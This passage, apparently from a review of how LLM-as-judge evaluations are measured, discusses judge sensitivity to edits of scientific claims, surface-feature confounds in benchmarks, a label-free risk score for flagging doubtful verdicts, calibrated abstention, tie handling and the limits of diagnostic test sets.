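A good judge needs high *S* and *R*. A judge that gives the same verdict on everything has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1.

The property in this case was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope, while removing "may" strengthens the claim without widening it. Changing only the formatting or word order should not affect the verdict.

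Three people labelled 478 edits without knowing what each was meant to do. Chen and colleagues kept 246 edits that made the claim go further and 96 that left it unchanged. Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge that held *S* at 0.90 or higher.

On average, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. They detected 38.3% of the changes in scope and 26.2% of the changes in strength. They did worst on removals of a cautious word such as "may", which changed only 21.0% of verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest *R*, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093.

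These figures make the comparison between judges look more exact than it is. Llama 4 Scout's cut-off gave it an *S* of 0.979, and a looser one might have raised its *R*. The test also covered only one property and used mostly small or inexpensive judges. Judges noticed nearly all the planted logical errors in M-JudgeBench, so their sensitivity depends on the kind of change. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that asking for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they did not run that experiment.

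They also found that simple programs given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% of those in RM-Bench. In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response would be right 59.7% of the time. Part of a judge's good score could therefore come from such cues, though these results don't show that judges use them.

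### Spotting unreliable verdicts one by one

Overall accuracy does not tell a user which verdicts to check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to find the doubtful ones without using any labels. Their method takes a panel of judges and gives each item a risk score based on three warning signs:

- *U*: the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
- *C*: individual judges are unsure, or differ from what the other judges' answers would predict.
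- *V*: the judges' answers shift when the order of the responses or the wording of the instructions changes.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other unlabelled items, and the score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − *U*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *V*)]^(1/3).

One LLMBar item had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gave it a risk of 0.794. The panel voted three to two for the wrong response on this item.

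The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong, first on all test items and then on the half with the lowest risk scores. The last column gives the chance that a wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The HaluEval and MMLU scores use only the first two signs.

| Benchmark | Test items | Wrong, all items | Wrong, lowest-risk half | Wrong verdict ranked riskier |
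|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 3,465 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 0.70 |
| HaluEval | 4,000 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 0.73 |
| MMLU | 5,617 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 0.79 |
| LLMBar | 83 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 0.65 |
| LLMEval² | 40 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 0.63 |

The method worked well on exam questions, but on Chatbot Arena and LLMBar it left many errors in the supposedly safer half. It was only slightly better than a simpler measure, the uncertainty in the judges' average probability. Over the five benchmarks, the last column averages 0.702 for the full method and 0.673 for the simpler one.

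The method's main advantage over counting votes is on items where the judges agree. In one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose the wrong response, but their answers shifted so much when the order of the responses changed that the risk score was 0.967. Counting votes would have marked this item as safe. But if all the judges confidently make the same mistake, whatever the order or instructions, the method will miss it too.

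### Confidence and abstention

A benchmark that forces a choice scores a verdict the same whether the judge is 51% or 99% sure of it. Suppose two judges each get 800 of 1,000 pairs right, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. Judge A makes only 25 of its 200 errors on the 500 pairs where it is most confident. Judge B's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so about 100 of its errors fall in its most confident half. If people check each judge's other 500 pairs, 25 of judge A's errors go uncorrected, compared with about 100 of judge B's.

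If a judge's confidence is also calibrated, so that it matches how often the judge is right, a user can work out when to ask a person. If a wrong verdict costs *W* and a human check costs *H*, and the check always finds the right answer, it is worth asking when

1 − *p* > *H*/*W*,

where *p* is the judge's confidence. With errors ten times as costly as checks, the judge should abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%.

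A judge that declares a tie rates the two responses as equally good, while one that abstains can't determine which is better. Most benchmarks don't let judges abstain. A fairer test would report the error rate at several levels of abstention, as Ba and colleagues do. Many providers don't release the probabilities behind a model's output, which makes this harder and is why Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their study.

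Their results do suggest that judges still handle ties badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with chance agreement at that level, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.77. More likely, the 84.9% excludes pairs that people called ties and the kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.511 would then mean about 67% agreement over all pairs, hardly better than the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023.

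Standard benchmarks also seldom include responses written to sway the judge, so a high score is little evidence that a judge would resist them.

### Whether separate tests are enough

There is a good case for using separate diagnostic sets to cover the errors a benchmark leaves out, since no benchmark can test everything. Controlled tests isolate the cause of an error far better than ordinary response pairs do, and some, such as those that vary the volume of a recording, don't apply to text benchmarks. Adding every known error to one benchmark would also make its average score even harder to interpret.

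A diagnostic set has to report each error separately, or it has the same weakness as an ordinary benchmark. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set that tests how judges handle different criteria, irrelevant cues, and single scoring compared with pairwise choice. For example, a judge may score answer A above answer B when it sees them separately but prefer B when it compares them. But the main results combine these tests into overall agreement and similar measures. People checked the structure of the items but not whether the verdicts were right. The set also came from the same process as the training data for the researchers' own judge, which had the highest agreement.

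Diagnostic sets also can't show how often an error matters in practice. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested missed most small changes to a claim, but the responses in ordinary pairs usually differ in many other ways. Estimating the effect on real verdicts requires testing judges on ordinary pairs as well.

Benchmarks can provide some of the missing information without a new test set. Any benchmark that shows pairs in both orders can report how often verdicts flip, and any that collects human votes can keep the ties and score them separately. Where a judge provides probabilities, researchers can also publish the error rate of its most confident verdicts. Measuring own-model preference, the effect of loudness and sensitivity to small edits requires separate tests, which help users only if researchers run them on the same judges as in the main rankings.
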